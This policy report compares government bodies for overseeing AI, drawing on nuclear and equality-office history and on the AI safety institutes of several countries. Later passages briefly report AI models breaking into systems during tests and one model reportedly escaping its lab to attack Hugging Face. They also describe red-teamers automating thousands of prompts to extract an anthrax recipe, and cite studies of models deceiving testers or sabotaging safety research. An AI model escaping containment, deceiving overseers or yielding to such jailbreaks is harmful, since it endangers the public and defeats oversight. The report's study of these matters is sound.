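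The U.S. Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a five-member Atomic Energy Commission to manage a technology that was then mostly military. The law allowed no private commercial use, according to a history from today's regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). In 1954 Congress opened nuclear power to private companies. The Atomic Energy Commission's main functions were then to develop and test weapons, promote commercial nuclear power and regulate the industry's safety. Weapons and promotion took most of its attention and resources, according to another NRC history.

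In 1961 the commission separated its regulatory staff from the rest of the agency and had them report directly to the commissioners, a smaller change than splitting the agency. But the same five commissioners were still responsible for both promoting and regulating nuclear power. During the 1960s a growing number of critics said the rules were too weak on radiation, reactor safety, the siting of plants and the environment. In 1971 a federal appeals court held that the commission's way of applying NEPA made a mockery of that law. Long public hearings followed on whether emergency cooling would prevent a reactor core from melting, and some of the government's own experts testified that they doubted the commission's standards. The commission tightened those standards in December 1973.

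By 1974 the attacks on the Atomic Energy Commission's regulation were so strong that Congress decided to abolish the commission. The NRC notes that supporters and critics of nuclear power agreed on separating promotion from regulation. Supporters had their own reason, since public distrust of the regulator was bad for the industry. The oil crisis gave Congress another motive, and the bill in the Senate Committee on Government Operations' *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974) also gathered federal energy research into one administration. President Ford signed the act on 11 October 1974, and the two successor bodies opened on 19 January 1975. According to Wellock and Boyle's *Atomic Fission* (2025), the research body became part of the new Department of Energy in 1977.

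The NRC (2014) later wrote of its own founding that by separating regulator and promoter the United States "led the way in ensuring credible oversight of the nuclear industry". After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island power station, however, a presidential commission concluded that the NRC had kept some of its predecessor's promotional outlook and recommended replacing the five commissioners with a single head. President Carter kept the commissioners but gave the chairman more power. Much of the NRC's staff had come from its predecessor, so four years of legal separation had not been enough to change how they worked.

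Both successors also survived attempts to dismantle them in the early 1980s, according to Wellock and Boyle. Industry and many members of Congress later came to blame the NRC for slow and costly licensing. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 gave the NRC new tools to strengthen its workforce and required it to rewrite its mission statement so that regulation would not unnecessarily limit nuclear power. In 2025 President Trump ordered deadlines for licensing decisions and dismissed a commissioner. The legal split between regulation and promotion has lasted half a century, but elected leaders have brought part of the promotional aim back into the regulator.

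AI testing bodies in departments that also promote the industry face a similar conflict. The nuclear case suggests that an internal barrier between testing and promotion is worth having but may not convince outsiders, because the same people remain in charge of both.

### Women's policy offices

In equality policy, as in AI safety, other ministries make most of the relevant decisions. The United States opened a Women's Bureau in 1920, but most countries set up national offices after a 1975 United Nations conference in Mexico City called for them. Like environment ministries, these offices spread around the time of UN events. Governments have used almost every form, including ministries, agencies, commissions and advisers to the prime minister.

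France had one of the strongest equality bodies. Yvette Roudy's Ministry of Women's Rights, under President Mitterrand from 1981 to 1986, had more resources than any French equality body since. It led the American political scientists Dorothy McBride Stetson and Amy Mazur to ask why it was so powerful, whether that power made a difference and whether offices elsewhere had the same effect. Their 1995 book *Comparative State Feminism* covered 13 rich democracies and Poland. They judged that, except in Poland under communism, the offices had to varying degrees reduced inequality through policy and given women's groups access to policymaking.

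Researchers have since disagreed about whether a central unit covering every ministry works better than an office for one field. Valiente's 2007 review, *Developing Countries and New Democracies Matter*, found that studies of rich democracies mostly favour the broad mandate, because inequality runs through education, work and family life alike. Researchers studying poorer countries and new democracies are more doubtful, because ministries guard their independence, the unit cannot punish those that ignore it, and a small staff cannot cover the whole of government. Most research on rich countries also found that budgets and staff made little difference, while studies elsewhere describe shortages of both as a chronic handicap. This is probably because resources matter up to some minimum, which most offices in rich countries already have.

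After the book, Stetson and Mazur founded the Research Network on Gender Politics and the State, whose members followed 132 policy debates in rich democracies from 1970 on. They counted a full success when the office took up the women's movement's demands and brought them into the debate, and the movement gained a place in the process and got the policy it wanted. Mazur (2005) gave these preliminary results in *The Impact of Women's Participation and Leadership on Policy Outcomes*.

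| Subject of the debate | Debates | Full success |
|---|---|---|
| Women's political representation | 33 | 48% |
| Prostitution | 30 | 37% |
| Abortion | 33 | 33% |
| Job training | 24 | 22% |
| Each country's most prominent issue | 12 | 8% |

Overall, 30% of the debates were full successes and another 8% were partial successes. These figures are rough, since the percentages for all outcomes add up to 105. In nearly a third of the debates, women's groups gained something even though the office did nothing for them.

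Mazur found no single type of office behind the successes. Some had their own budget and staff, some had feminist leaders who were close to power, and some had both. The policy area mattered more than the type of office. Unions and employers controlled job training and saw no reason to treat it as an equality issue. In France, Italy and Spain, advocates built a separate network for equal employment, but it hardly affected the main policy. An AI safety office may face the same obstacle in industrial policy, where ministries and companies have worked together for years without it.

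Mazur later surveyed national equality bodies for the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe. Of 56 bodies, 42 answered, supplying 183 stories of success (Mazur 2024, *Editor's Note 22 (3)*, *French Politics*). Reported staff numbers ranged from 104 in Sweden to three in Ukraine. No type, size or rank of body explained success, though closeness to a minister or the head of government seemed to help. Keeping the same staff and head of office when governments changed seemed to matter most.

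This finding is useful for anyone designing an AI body, but it is based on officials' descriptions of their own achievements. Because every office reported some, the study cannot show what distinguishes successful offices from unsuccessful ones. Mazur also recommends founding these bodies by statute, which is sensible advice for keeping staff in place, but the survey did not show that statutory bodies do better.

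A body's form may matter more when hostile leaders take office. *Disparate Fates in Challenging Times* compares women's ministries in New Zealand and British Columbia under incoming right-wing governments, and argues that institutional differences made British Columbia's more vulnerable. It ceased to be a separate ministry in 2001, while New Zealand's survived.

### A student study of how agencies arise

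Kelly's *Paths to an AI Agency* examines the origins of American agencies for lessons about AI. It is a student's four-week project for a 2023 course on AI governance, so it is much weaker evidence than the research above. It covers four cases in detail, including the EPA and the Department of Homeland Security, and nine more briefly. Kelly concludes that large agencies are harder to create than small ones, that governments usually build agencies from existing units, and that agencies often follow a clear crisis, sometimes after years of campaigning.

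The EPA, the Department of Homeland Security and both successors to the Atomic Energy Commission began with staff from older bodies, which supports the claim about existing units.

The claim about crises fits homeland security, but many environment ministries were created after UN conferences rather than crises, and Israel's cyber directorate came out of a planned reorganisation.

The size of a reorganisation is a poor guide to how hard it is to pass. President Bush signed the law creating the Department of Homeland Security, with 170,000 staff, less than six months after proposing the department. The much smaller nuclear reorganisation took about 16 months to become law after President Nixon proposed it in June 1973. A recent attack can evidently make a huge reorganisation easier to pass than a modest one in calmer times, though not make the resulting body easier to run.

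Kelly's cases also leave out defunct agencies. The political scientist David Lewis found that 62% of the federal agencies created after 1946 no longer existed by 1997, and that political turnover was one of the main causes.

### What recurs, and which cases people study

| Field | Time to the main change | What prompted it | What stayed with other bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| US homeland security | 15 months | Pressure from Congress after an attack | The FBI and the CIA |
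| Israeli cybersecurity | About 6 years | A dispute over civilian defence, then a planned review | The army and security services |
| Japanese cybersecurity | 10 years | Growing attacks and a new law | The police and armed forces |
| US nuclear safety | About 20 years from the 1954 law | Lost confidence and an oil crisis | Weapons and promotion |

All three security coordinators led to stronger bodies, which counts against Stix's fear that a country could get stuck with a weak one. But the oldest and most powerful services kept their independence each time, so the new body still had to negotiate with them. A country that founds an AI agency should expect its intelligence services to stay outside it and to hold some of the most important evidence about dangerous models.

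These histories are also a biased sample, because failures lead to hearings, inquiries and books, while an office that quietly does its job leaves little for historians to write about. Suppose 100 governments have a coordinating office and 20 of the offices fail. If researchers write up half the failures but only one in 20 successes, the literature will contain ten failures and four successes. A reader would conclude that the failure rate is about 70%, when it is actually 20%. Mazur's survey has the opposite bias, because it collected successes.

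The President's Council on Year 2000 Conversion was an American coordinating body that seldom appears in these debates. President Clinton set it up in 1998 because many computers stored years as two digits and might fail when 1999 ended. John Koskinen ran it with a small staff and worked through the agencies and industry groups that owned the computers. Few serious failures followed, and the council closed in 2000. It had a fixed deadline, a problem that every agency wanted to solve and a president who cared. Few coordinators have these advantages. Nobody can be sure how much the council achieved, because countries that prepared much less also had few failures.

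## AI bodies built as networks or coordinating offices

The Year 2000 council worked through existing organisations, and several governments have built their AI bodies similarly. France and Germany each grouped existing agencies under a new name. Japan, Canada and India each put a small office at the centre of a wider group of ministries or researchers. Australia has a small testing institute and, since July 2026, a coordinating office beside the prime minister. The American Super Intelligence Force is a group of senior officials assigned to write a report. None of these bodies has its own power to issue orders to companies.

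| Body | Legal form and host | Money and staff | Work so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| France, INESIA (2025) | Network of four state organisations, no legal entity | The members' own | Joint tests with other countries, a two-year work programme |
| Germany, AISI Deutschland (2026) | Virtual institute inside two federal agencies | The agencies' own; no long-term plan in October 2026 | Start-up and contacts with foreign institutes |
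| Japan, AI Safety Institute (2024) | Cross-ministry institute inside a public IT agency | About 30 people at the end of 2025, with a target of 200 | Guides to testing, joint tests |
| Canada, AI Safety Institute (2024) | Office in the industry department, with research partners | C$50 million over five years | Research grants |
| India, AI Safety Institute (2025) | Hub in the national AI programme, universities as spokes | Part of that programme | Research projects |
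| Australia, AI Safety Institute (2025) | Unit of the industry department | A$29.9 million over four years | Risk monitoring; planned its own testing from April 2026 |
| Australia, Office of AI (2026) | Office in the prime minister's department | Unclear at its founding | Preparing a national AI standard |
| United States, Super Intelligence Force (2026) | Task force under the president | Officials who keep their other jobs | Dates for six companies' voluntary commitments |

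### France: four organisations and no new one

France announced its National Institute for AI Evaluation and Security (INESIA) on 31 January 2025, shortly before it hosted an international AI summit in Paris. The government brought together four existing organisations, as Wählisch (2026) explains in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, and did not create a separate legal entity. The four are the national cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria, the national measurement and testing laboratory LNE, and PEReN, a government office whose data scientists help regulators examine digital platforms.

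Two offices steer INESIA. The General Secretariat for Defence and National Security, which includes ANSSI, coordinates security policy for the prime minister. The Directorate General for Enterprises, part of the economy ministry, supports business. Their respective aims of security and growth may conflict when a test result is bad for a French company.

INESIA has no legal personality, so it cannot hire anyone, hold a budget or sign a contract. If a developer offered it pre-deployment access to a model, one of its four members would have to sign the confidentiality agreement and supply the computers. The arrangement did give France laboratories, security clearances and experienced staff from the first day, without a statute. But each member's director answers mainly for another task, so work for INESIA is secondary, and Biber's theory predicts that it will suffer whenever a member is busy.

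Early in 2026, INESIA published a work programme for 2026 and 2027 that covers support for regulators, the large-scale risks of advanced models, and the performance and reliability of AI systems. French teams also took part in the international network's joint tests, in which several institutes ran the same tests in different languages or on AI agents and compared the results. This output is mostly plans and methods, which show that the four members can work together but give little evidence of how quickly they would examine a dangerous new model.

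### Germany: a virtual institute

Germany signed the Seoul statement in May 2024, but its National Security Council, which Chancellor Friedrich Merz chairs, did not decide to set up an institute until 8 June 2026. By then, Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, had raised the pressure. According to dpa-AFX's *Bund plant KI-Sicherheitsinstitut für bessere Risikoanalyse*, the model had found software flaws, some of which had gone unnoticed for decades, and the German government at first had no access to it. Wählisch reports that the institute gained wider attention during a public debate over whether attackers could use Mythos against the country's financial system.

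The German government chose to start with a "virtual" institute whose core staff came from two existing agencies, the Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency, which regulates telecoms and energy networks. Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) report in *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* that this core team was working by early August, about eight weeks after the decision, and was already in contact with the British and French institutes and the EU's AI Office. The institute formally launched on 31 August as AISI Deutschland.

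The BSI handles "security", meaning protecting AI systems and their data against attack and misuse. The Federal Network Agency handles "safety", meaning unintended errors, such as a self-driving car noticing an obstacle too late or a medical system missing a tumour. dpa-AFX's *Deutsches KI-Sicherheitsinstitut geht in Berlin an den Start* (2026) points out that the line between the two is not always clear, because models from Anthropic and OpenAI had recently broken into real companies' computer systems during tests, without anyone intending it. Such an incident is both a cyber-attack and an unintended error, so unless the two agencies agree beforehand who leads, both may investigate it or each may wait for the other.

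The arrangement also weakens the separation between the institute and regulators. AISI Deutschland will have no regulatory duties, and Pralle and colleagues report that interest groups wanted it clearly separate from the regulators so that developers would trust it with their models. But the government plans to make the Federal Network Agency the central authority for enforcing the EU's AI law in Germany, so a developer that shares information with the institute may be sharing it with colleagues of the officials who supervise its products. The problem is smaller for frontier developers, though it remains, because the EU's AI Office, not the German agency, enforces the rules for general-purpose models.

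#### What the institute should study

Bitkom (2026), Germany's digital industry association, wants the institute to avoid duplicating the two agencies' work. Wählisch reports that it favours a narrow research mandate, limited to the threats that frontier models pose to national security and technological sovereignty. Researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want a wider remit that also covers ethics, privacy, human control over AI systems, and the use of AI by employers, hospitals, the police and other public services.

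The German government has moved towards a broader mandate for the institute. According to Pralle and colleagues, the National Security Council's decision seems to refer mainly to cybersecurity, but the digital ministry has announced that the institute will cover more subjects and gain capacity in a second phase. The institute is also to assess the opportunities that advanced models bring to Germany and to pass security findings on to businesses and civil society.

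The wider mandate gives the institute a second, more visible duty, assessing opportunities, which on Biber's theory could crowd out safety testing. With a narrow mandate, few people outside the security services would notice what the institute does, and the history of the American environmental council suggests that a small body with few outside supporters is easy to defund. For an institute that still borrows its staff, the narrow mandate is probably the more realistic starting point.

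#### Berlin, and the question of pay

Munich, Saarbrücken, Darmstadt and Berlin competed to host the institute. The state governments of Bavaria and Saarland wrote to the federal government to press their cases. In late August, dts Nachrichtenagentur's *Bundesregierung siedelt KI-Sicherheitsinstitut in Berlin an* (2026) relayed a report that Berlin had won, probably because the government wanted the institute close to its own work. The chancellery and the digital and interior ministries took part in the choice. The government seems to have valued access to ministers over Munich's larger number of technology companies to recruit from.

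Recruitment may matter more to the institute's future than its location. A German rule stops organisations that depend on federal money from paying staff more than comparable federal employees earn. Digital minister Karsten Wildberger has promised world-class experts who can test new models quickly, but the companies that build those models pay far more than the civil service. Bitkom asked for a statute that would include a targeted exemption from the pay rule and eventually give the institute access to classified material.

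Pralle and colleagues raise the possibility of a limited liability company (a GmbH) owned by the federal government, which could recruit and buy equipment more flexibly than a government office. SPRIND, Germany's agency for breakthrough innovations, has been such a company since 2019. It still needed a law, at the end of 2023, to loosen the pay rule and other budget restrictions, so a company form without a statute might not solve the problem. It also wouldn't guarantee independence, because the owner of a GmbH, here the government, can give its managers binding instructions. A ministry that disliked a finding would have as much formal control over the company as it has over many ordinary agencies.

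In October 2026 the German government had no concrete long-term plans for the institute's organisation, staff or money, according to *Schrittweiser Ausbau des KI-Sicherheitsinstituts AISI* (2026), the Bundestag's summary of a reply to members of parliament. *Bundesregierung*, an account of the government's answers that month on the technology blog mobiFlip, adds that the BSI was in contact with Anthropic about Mythos but had not tested the model. The BSI had, however, examined a July incident in which an OpenAI test model reportedly left its laboratory environment and attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. By October the British institute was testing the latest frontier models.

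The Bundestag's *Debatte über die Sicherheit der Künstlichen Intelligenz* (2026) reports that the Greens, who are in opposition, asked parliament in November to turn the institute into a strong, independent testing body and to give the BSI more staff, money and equipment. Members sent the motion to committee. Opposition motions rarely pass in Germany, but this one at least makes the government explain in public how the second phase will work. Wählisch also asks who must act when the institute finds a serious threat, since German law does not yet specify this.

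### Japan, Canada and India: small offices with partners

Japan opened its AI Safety Institute in February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the industry ministry. About a dozen ministries and agencies, including those for defence, foreign affairs, communications and education, take part in its work through a joint committee. The host agency supplies offices, administration and a legal identity, so Japan did not need a new law or organisation.

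In September 2024 Japan's AI Safety Institute published a guide to what testers should examine for AI safety and another on red teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It also compared Japanese guidelines with the American risk framework from NIST, so that companies could see where the two overlap. This work suits a small office backed by many ministries. Others rely on these documents to run their tests, but the documents do not show what a new model can do.

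In December 2025, when Japan's AI Safety Institute had about 30 people, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi announced that it would quickly double its staff and aim for 200, roughly the size of the British institute. The institute had once planned to do no research of its own and to rely on foreign tests, but it was now to become more like a testing laboratory. Hiring may be harder than funding, because Japan's cyber office already struggles to find specialists and the two bodies will compete for some of the same people.

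Japan also has a coordinator with a statutory basis, which is rare. The AI Promotion Act of May 2025 created an AI Strategic Headquarters, led by the prime minister and including every cabinet minister. The law mainly aims to spread the technology. It also lets the government investigate harmful uses of AI and advise companies, but it provides for no fines. The headquarters has an advantage over the American environmental council because the country's leaders are already members, so nobody has to win their attention. Their officials still have to bring them something worth discussing.

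Canada announced its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years, about 2% of a C$2.4 billion AI package that was mostly for computing power. The institute is a small office in the industry department, and most of the research happens elsewhere. CIFAR, a research organisation that also runs much of the national AI strategy, gives grants to university scientists who propose their own projects. The National Research Council, the government's laboratory network, works on questions the government chooses.

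Canada's design makes sensible use of the country's strength in academic AI research, since the institute can draw on leading scientists without paying industry salaries. But research funded by grants follows an academic timetable. A university group that wins money for a one-year project cannot drop it when a company offers a new model for two weeks of testing, and the group may lack the secure computers the company would require. The design is therefore better suited to improving the science of AI safety than to answering an urgent question from a minister.

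India took the network model furthest. In January 2025 the government announced an AI safety institute with a "hub and spoke" structure under the national AI programme. The spokes are universities and technical institutes that work on subjects such as detecting deepfakes, reducing bias and labelling AI-made content. They can cover many languages and regions that a single laboratory in Delhi would miss, but a hub without its own testers can draw only on the research its spokes choose to do.

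### Australia: an institute and an Office of AI

The Australian government announced its AI Safety Institute on 25 November 2025. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2025), a ministerial briefing later released under freedom of information law, describes in unusual detail how long it takes to open even a small unit inside a department. Officials set up a project board, planned recruitment and bought computer systems under the government's procurement and security rules. They expected hiring to take several months and to slow over Christmas. The department already monitored AI risks and dealt with foreign institutes, so that work could continue from the start. Testing frontier models in-house was the hardest part, and officials planned to begin it by 30 April 2026.

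The institute's staff are ordinary public servants, bound by the usual rules on security and conflicts of interest. These rules protect against capture, but by hiring public servants the department gave up the freedom over pay that Germans are debating. The institute had only recently appointed a general manager when Henry Fraser, a law scholar at Queensland University of Technology, wrote about it in mid-2026.

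On 15 July 2026 the government created a second body, the Office of AI, in the prime minister's department. According to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI*, it will coordinate government agencies to design and legislate a national AI standard and to "unlock AI training in Australia". The standard will include mandatory energy and water requirements for large data centres and strong copyright protections for Australian creators. The office works with the industry minister and that minister's department, where the safety institute is based.

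The institute studies what AI systems can do and what harm they cause, and the office prepares law. Both also have a coordinating role, since the institute's tasks include advising and coordinating action across government. The office's published duties concern data centres, investment and copyright, and do not mention dangerous models. If the institute found one, it is not obvious whether it should tell its own minister, who is also responsible for industrial growth, or the office beside the prime minister, which has more influence but no stated responsibility for dangerous models.

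Fraser makes a similar criticism. A group of ministers had just jointly published a list of "safety priorities", including a legal duty of care for digital services, privacy reform, safety at work, consumer risks and rules for automated decisions in government. Fraser argues that most of these were old promises under a new heading, and that nobody had explained who would coordinate them. The Office of AI's role, resources and powers were then unclear, as was its involvement in the list. Fraser wants a better-funded, more independent institute with a clearer remit, and stronger powers to hold companies to account.

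The government's earlier record supports the worry about drift. It consulted for two and a half years on mandatory safeguards for high-risk AI, then abandoned them after a new industry minister took over in May 2025. It also spent 15 months and A$200,000 setting up an expert advisory body, which it scrapped in February 2026. No statute protected either project, so the government could easily end them when the minister or the political mood changed.

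The Australian design has some merit, though. The office has to deliver a specific standard, which, if parliament passes it, will bind companies even if a later prime minister is not interested. The American environmental council did best under a similar arrangement, in which a small office supported a duty that the law imposed on others. The weakness is that the duty being prepared covers a data centre's electricity and water use but not the behaviour of the models trained there.

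### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, a few days after AI company executives signed a voluntary accord at the White House. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) and later press accounts of the Force's charter. Vice President JD Vance is also a member. David Sacks, Trump's earlier AI adviser, and Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state, take part from outside government.

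The Force's main task is to report to Trump within 120 days, by about early February 2027. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* lists the report's subjects as AI risks, cybersecurity, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible harm from too much regulation. The Force will look at dangers in finance, energy, transport, farming, emergency services, biosecurity and water supply. It will also consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to bypass their systems' safeguards.

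Clayton has said that the risk of not being first in AI is high, which suggests how the group will approach these subjects. According to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*, which relays the Wall Street Journal, officials expect industry to remain mainly responsible for managing risks and the Force to recommend improvements that use existing government powers. Because safety is not the group's primary mandate, it may get less weight than it would in a dedicated safety body.

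The Force produced its first result in 60 days. The September accord set no dates for its four commitments. On 3 December, after a meeting with the Force, the White House published dates that all six signatories had accepted (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). The signatories are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
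|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models; engage an outside auditor; publish a plan and schedule for technical safeguards |
| End of January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those safeguards into force; try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

Coordinating secretariats are good at turning vague promises into checkable ones. This one got everyone to accept the same calendar, so anyone can ask on 1 January whether a company has hired an auditor. But the commitments are still voluntary, each company writes its own internal standards, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company can therefore meet every deadline and learn in the summer that its controls are poor, and the agreement doesn't require any particular response.

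In October, Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan said the initiative lacked a lasting strategy authorised by Congress, and her party colleague Josh Gottheimer doubted that it would produce concrete protections. The Force exists only by the president's decision, as Tom Ridge's homeland security office did in 2001. Its charter lets the administration extend it beyond 120 days or, as happened with Ridge's office, transfer its functions to a government agency.

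### Speed, cost, duplication and influence

Networks and coordinating offices opened quickly once governments had decided to create them. Germany had a working nucleus eight weeks after its decision, and the Super Intelligence Force was negotiating with companies within two months. However, Germany took two years to decide, and no organisational form shortens that stage. A quick opening does not provide testers either. Australia planned for five months between its announcement and its first in-house tests, and Japan's institute still had only about 30 people almost two years after it opened. A secretariat opens faster than an agency, but the delay in becoming able to examine models comes from hiring scientists and getting access, which every form of body has to do.

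The published budgets are small. Australia's A$29.9 million over four years is about A$7.5 million a year, or roughly US$5 million, and Canada's C$50 million over five years is about US$7 million a year. Both are smaller than the American testing centre's $10 million. If a technical specialist costs A$250,000 a year with overheads, Australia's annual budget would pay for 30 people and leave nothing for computing. Fraser therefore seems right that the institute cannot do everything on its list.

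The French and German networks look even cheaper, but mainly because their costs are hidden in the members' budgets. An engineer whom Inria or the BSI lends to the institute is unavailable for other work. A government that compares a network with an agency should count those hours, or the network will seem to cost almost nothing.

Coordination is supposed to solve the problem of duplication, but the American record is not encouraging. In June, the White House divided frontier-model work among the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA. The Force followed four months later, with a charter that covers some of the same ground. The Justice Department then formed its own Super Intelligence Task Force, whose jobs include serving as the department's main point of contact with the Force. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*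 (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that the new group will also sort out overlaps between investigations inside the department and absorb the work of an AI task force that the attorney general had announced only in January.

That may be reasonable, because a hub needs a contact in each ministry. But it also means that a company with a security breach could hear from the NSA, CISA, the Justice Department's group and the Force, and nothing public so far establishes which of them leads. The problem is smaller in Germany, where one institute combines two agencies, and in Australia, where the government has two coordinators. France seems to have avoided it best, perhaps because the members of its network had distinct specialities before they joined.

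Influence is the hardest to judge. Wählisch suggests asking whether an evaluation led a company to change a model, helped an authority prevent an incident, improved the defences of critical infrastructure or produced testing tools that others adopted. The networks can mostly claim the last, through shared methods and guides. The Force has the strongest claim to have influenced companies, and it did so without any testers, because the president had hosted the executives himself. But the companies had signed the accord before the Force existed, and the dates they accepted were for steps they had already promised. The Force's February report will be a harder test, because a legal duty to report security breaches would require companies to accept something they have not volunteered, and probably an act of Congress.

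## AI testing institutes inside larger departments: the United Kingdom and the United States

The Super Intelligence Force obtained dates from six companies without employing any testers. Britain and the United States have bodies of government scientists who test AI models, both announced in November 2023. Neither body has a basis in statute or powers over companies. In April 2024 they agreed to test models jointly and exchange staff, and late that year they published joint evaluations of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, according to the list of publications from Britain's AI Security Institute. By the autumn of 2026 the British institute was publishing several times a month and the government had promised it more money, while the American centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its findings.

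### Money, staff and pay in Britain

The UK's AI Security Institute says it gets £66 million a year. It has more than 100 technical staff, plus policy and operations teams, and can award more than £15 million in grants to outside researchers. It also has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion, presumably on top of the £66 million.

Larger figures in the press cover several years. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times profile, puts the government's total backing at £360 million, enough for about five and a half years at the current rate. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for the institute and £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. If the £120 million covers three years, it will raise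 the yearly budget by about 60%.

This money helps largely because it pays for people. Staff below the senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year (about $195,000), which is high for a civil servant but low for an AI researcher. Some gave up multimillion-dollar packages to join. Even if 100 technical staff all earned the maximum, their salaries would take less than a quarter of the budget. The American centre's whole $10 million would pay about 50 people at that rate and leave nothing for computers. Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge that the institute has been effective at bringing technical talent into government, and cite the Civil Service Commission's support for urgent and specialist recruitment. Germany's institute still lacks comparable freedom to set pay.

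Hiring from AI companies brings the institute closer to their interests. Many of its staff worked at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, and its chair, the investor Ian Hogarth, was an early backer of Anthropic, though he sold his shares after joining. In September 2026 Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, complained about a similar conflict at ARIA, a public agency that funds ambitious research. According to her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), ARIA's chair, Matt Clifford, had taken a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to keep his public post. The complaint does not concern the institute, but if the institute planned research with ARIA, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri want, the conflict would affect its work too.

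### A new name and a new department

The British government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025 and said the institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. Some researchers feared that it would also stop working on the danger that AI systems might act against their makers' wishes. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote in a letter to Parliament about the institute that the government had to consider risks "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them.

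Since the renaming, the institute's research appears to have changed less than its public image. It has published studies on chatbots' power to persuade voters, AI systems that try to deceive their testers, and whether AI models would sabotage safety research. It also ran a pilot study of AI and office productivity, which has little to do with security. Ministers could still narrow the work at any time because no statute defines it.

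On 22 July 2026 Prime Minister Andy Burnham broke up the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had hosted the UK's AI testing institute since its founding. According to the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, responsibility for the institute, AI strategy and the use of AI in public services moved to the Cabinet Office, which serves the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. The closed department's page, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*, confirms that its duties went to three successors. Recent descriptions of the institute as part of the science department are out of date, including the one still on the institute's website at the end of November.

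The Cabinet Office, the institute's new host, brings both advantages and conflicts of interest. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, now attends cabinet, so few layers separate the testers from senior ministers. But he also holds a post in the business and science department, whose purpose is growth. The Cabinet Office leads the adoption of AI across the civil service, and a new AI Taskforce beside the prime minister is responsible for realising AI's opportunities for growth and public services. If the institute found a danger in a product the civil service was about to buy, it would embarrass its own department.

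Outside opinion on the move is mixed. The Institute for Government, a think tank, had called the creation of the old science department a rare example of a reorganisation with a clear logic. Grace Carter of the software company Elastic told SC Magazine UK that the Cabinet Office placement signalled that AI was a concern of the whole government. She worried that cybersecurity policy had gone to a different department, where it was not a primary duty, although the institute depends on close work with the National Cyber Security Centre. The centre helped the institute tighten its security that autumn, so the two were still cooperating.

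For some time the institute's best link to the prime minister was Jade Leung, who was both its chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. She left both full-time jobs at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons and became the institute's vice-chair and a security adviser to the taskforce (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). The government said it would appoint a new adviser. The institute's directors can still approach the prime minister directly, as de Zoete and Burnikell did in November (*Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026).

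Parliament has found the institute harder to reach. In the letter *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (2026), Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons business committee, complained that the institute took almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and then offered a date when members would be away. A missed meeting is a small failing, but it matters because the institute keeps much of its research private and few people outside government have any other chance to question it.

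### Access to models, and Washington's say in it

When a developer shares an unreleased model, the institute's red team tries to make it do what the developer trained it to refuse. In a session that a New York Times reporter watched in May 2026, four testers asked a chatbot how to make anthrax. When it declined, they used an algorithm to send it thousands of prompts until it gave them a recipe. The testers send such results to the company, which tries to fix the weakness and reports back. They have found major gaps in every leading model they have tested, including one from OpenAI whose safeguards they broke in about six hours.

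How much else the companies share is less clear. The institute says it has "privileged access to their development approaches", but the New York Times reported that the institute's researchers do not learn how companies train and build the leading models. Both descriptions could be accurate if companies discuss their general methods and withhold the details.

The institute's reputation rests largely on its work on Claude Mythos, the Anthropic model that found long-hidden software flaws. In April 2026 the institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to the model, and it published results six days after Anthropic announced Mythos. CEPA, a think tank on transatlantic policy, described the evaluation as a warning that Mythos could break into previously secure critical infrastructure. The institute's own summary was more restrained, reporting continued improvement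 on short hacking exercises and significant improvement on multi-step simulated attacks.

Access became less certain in June. The US government stopped Anthropic from giving its latest models to any foreign national, and one member of the House of Lords complained that President Trump had given the company less than 90 minutes to act, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). In the same exchange, a minister said that the institute had been among a handful of organisations with access to both Mythos and a related model, Fable, before release. The US government later lifted part of the restriction. The Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* treated the episode as proof that decisions made abroad could quickly end Britain's access.

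In September the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the British institute's testers until American agencies had reviewed them, Politico reported on the 24th. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models* quotes a senior American official who said that this had been the policy "with every new frontier model that comes out". A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*, although the British government played down the effect.

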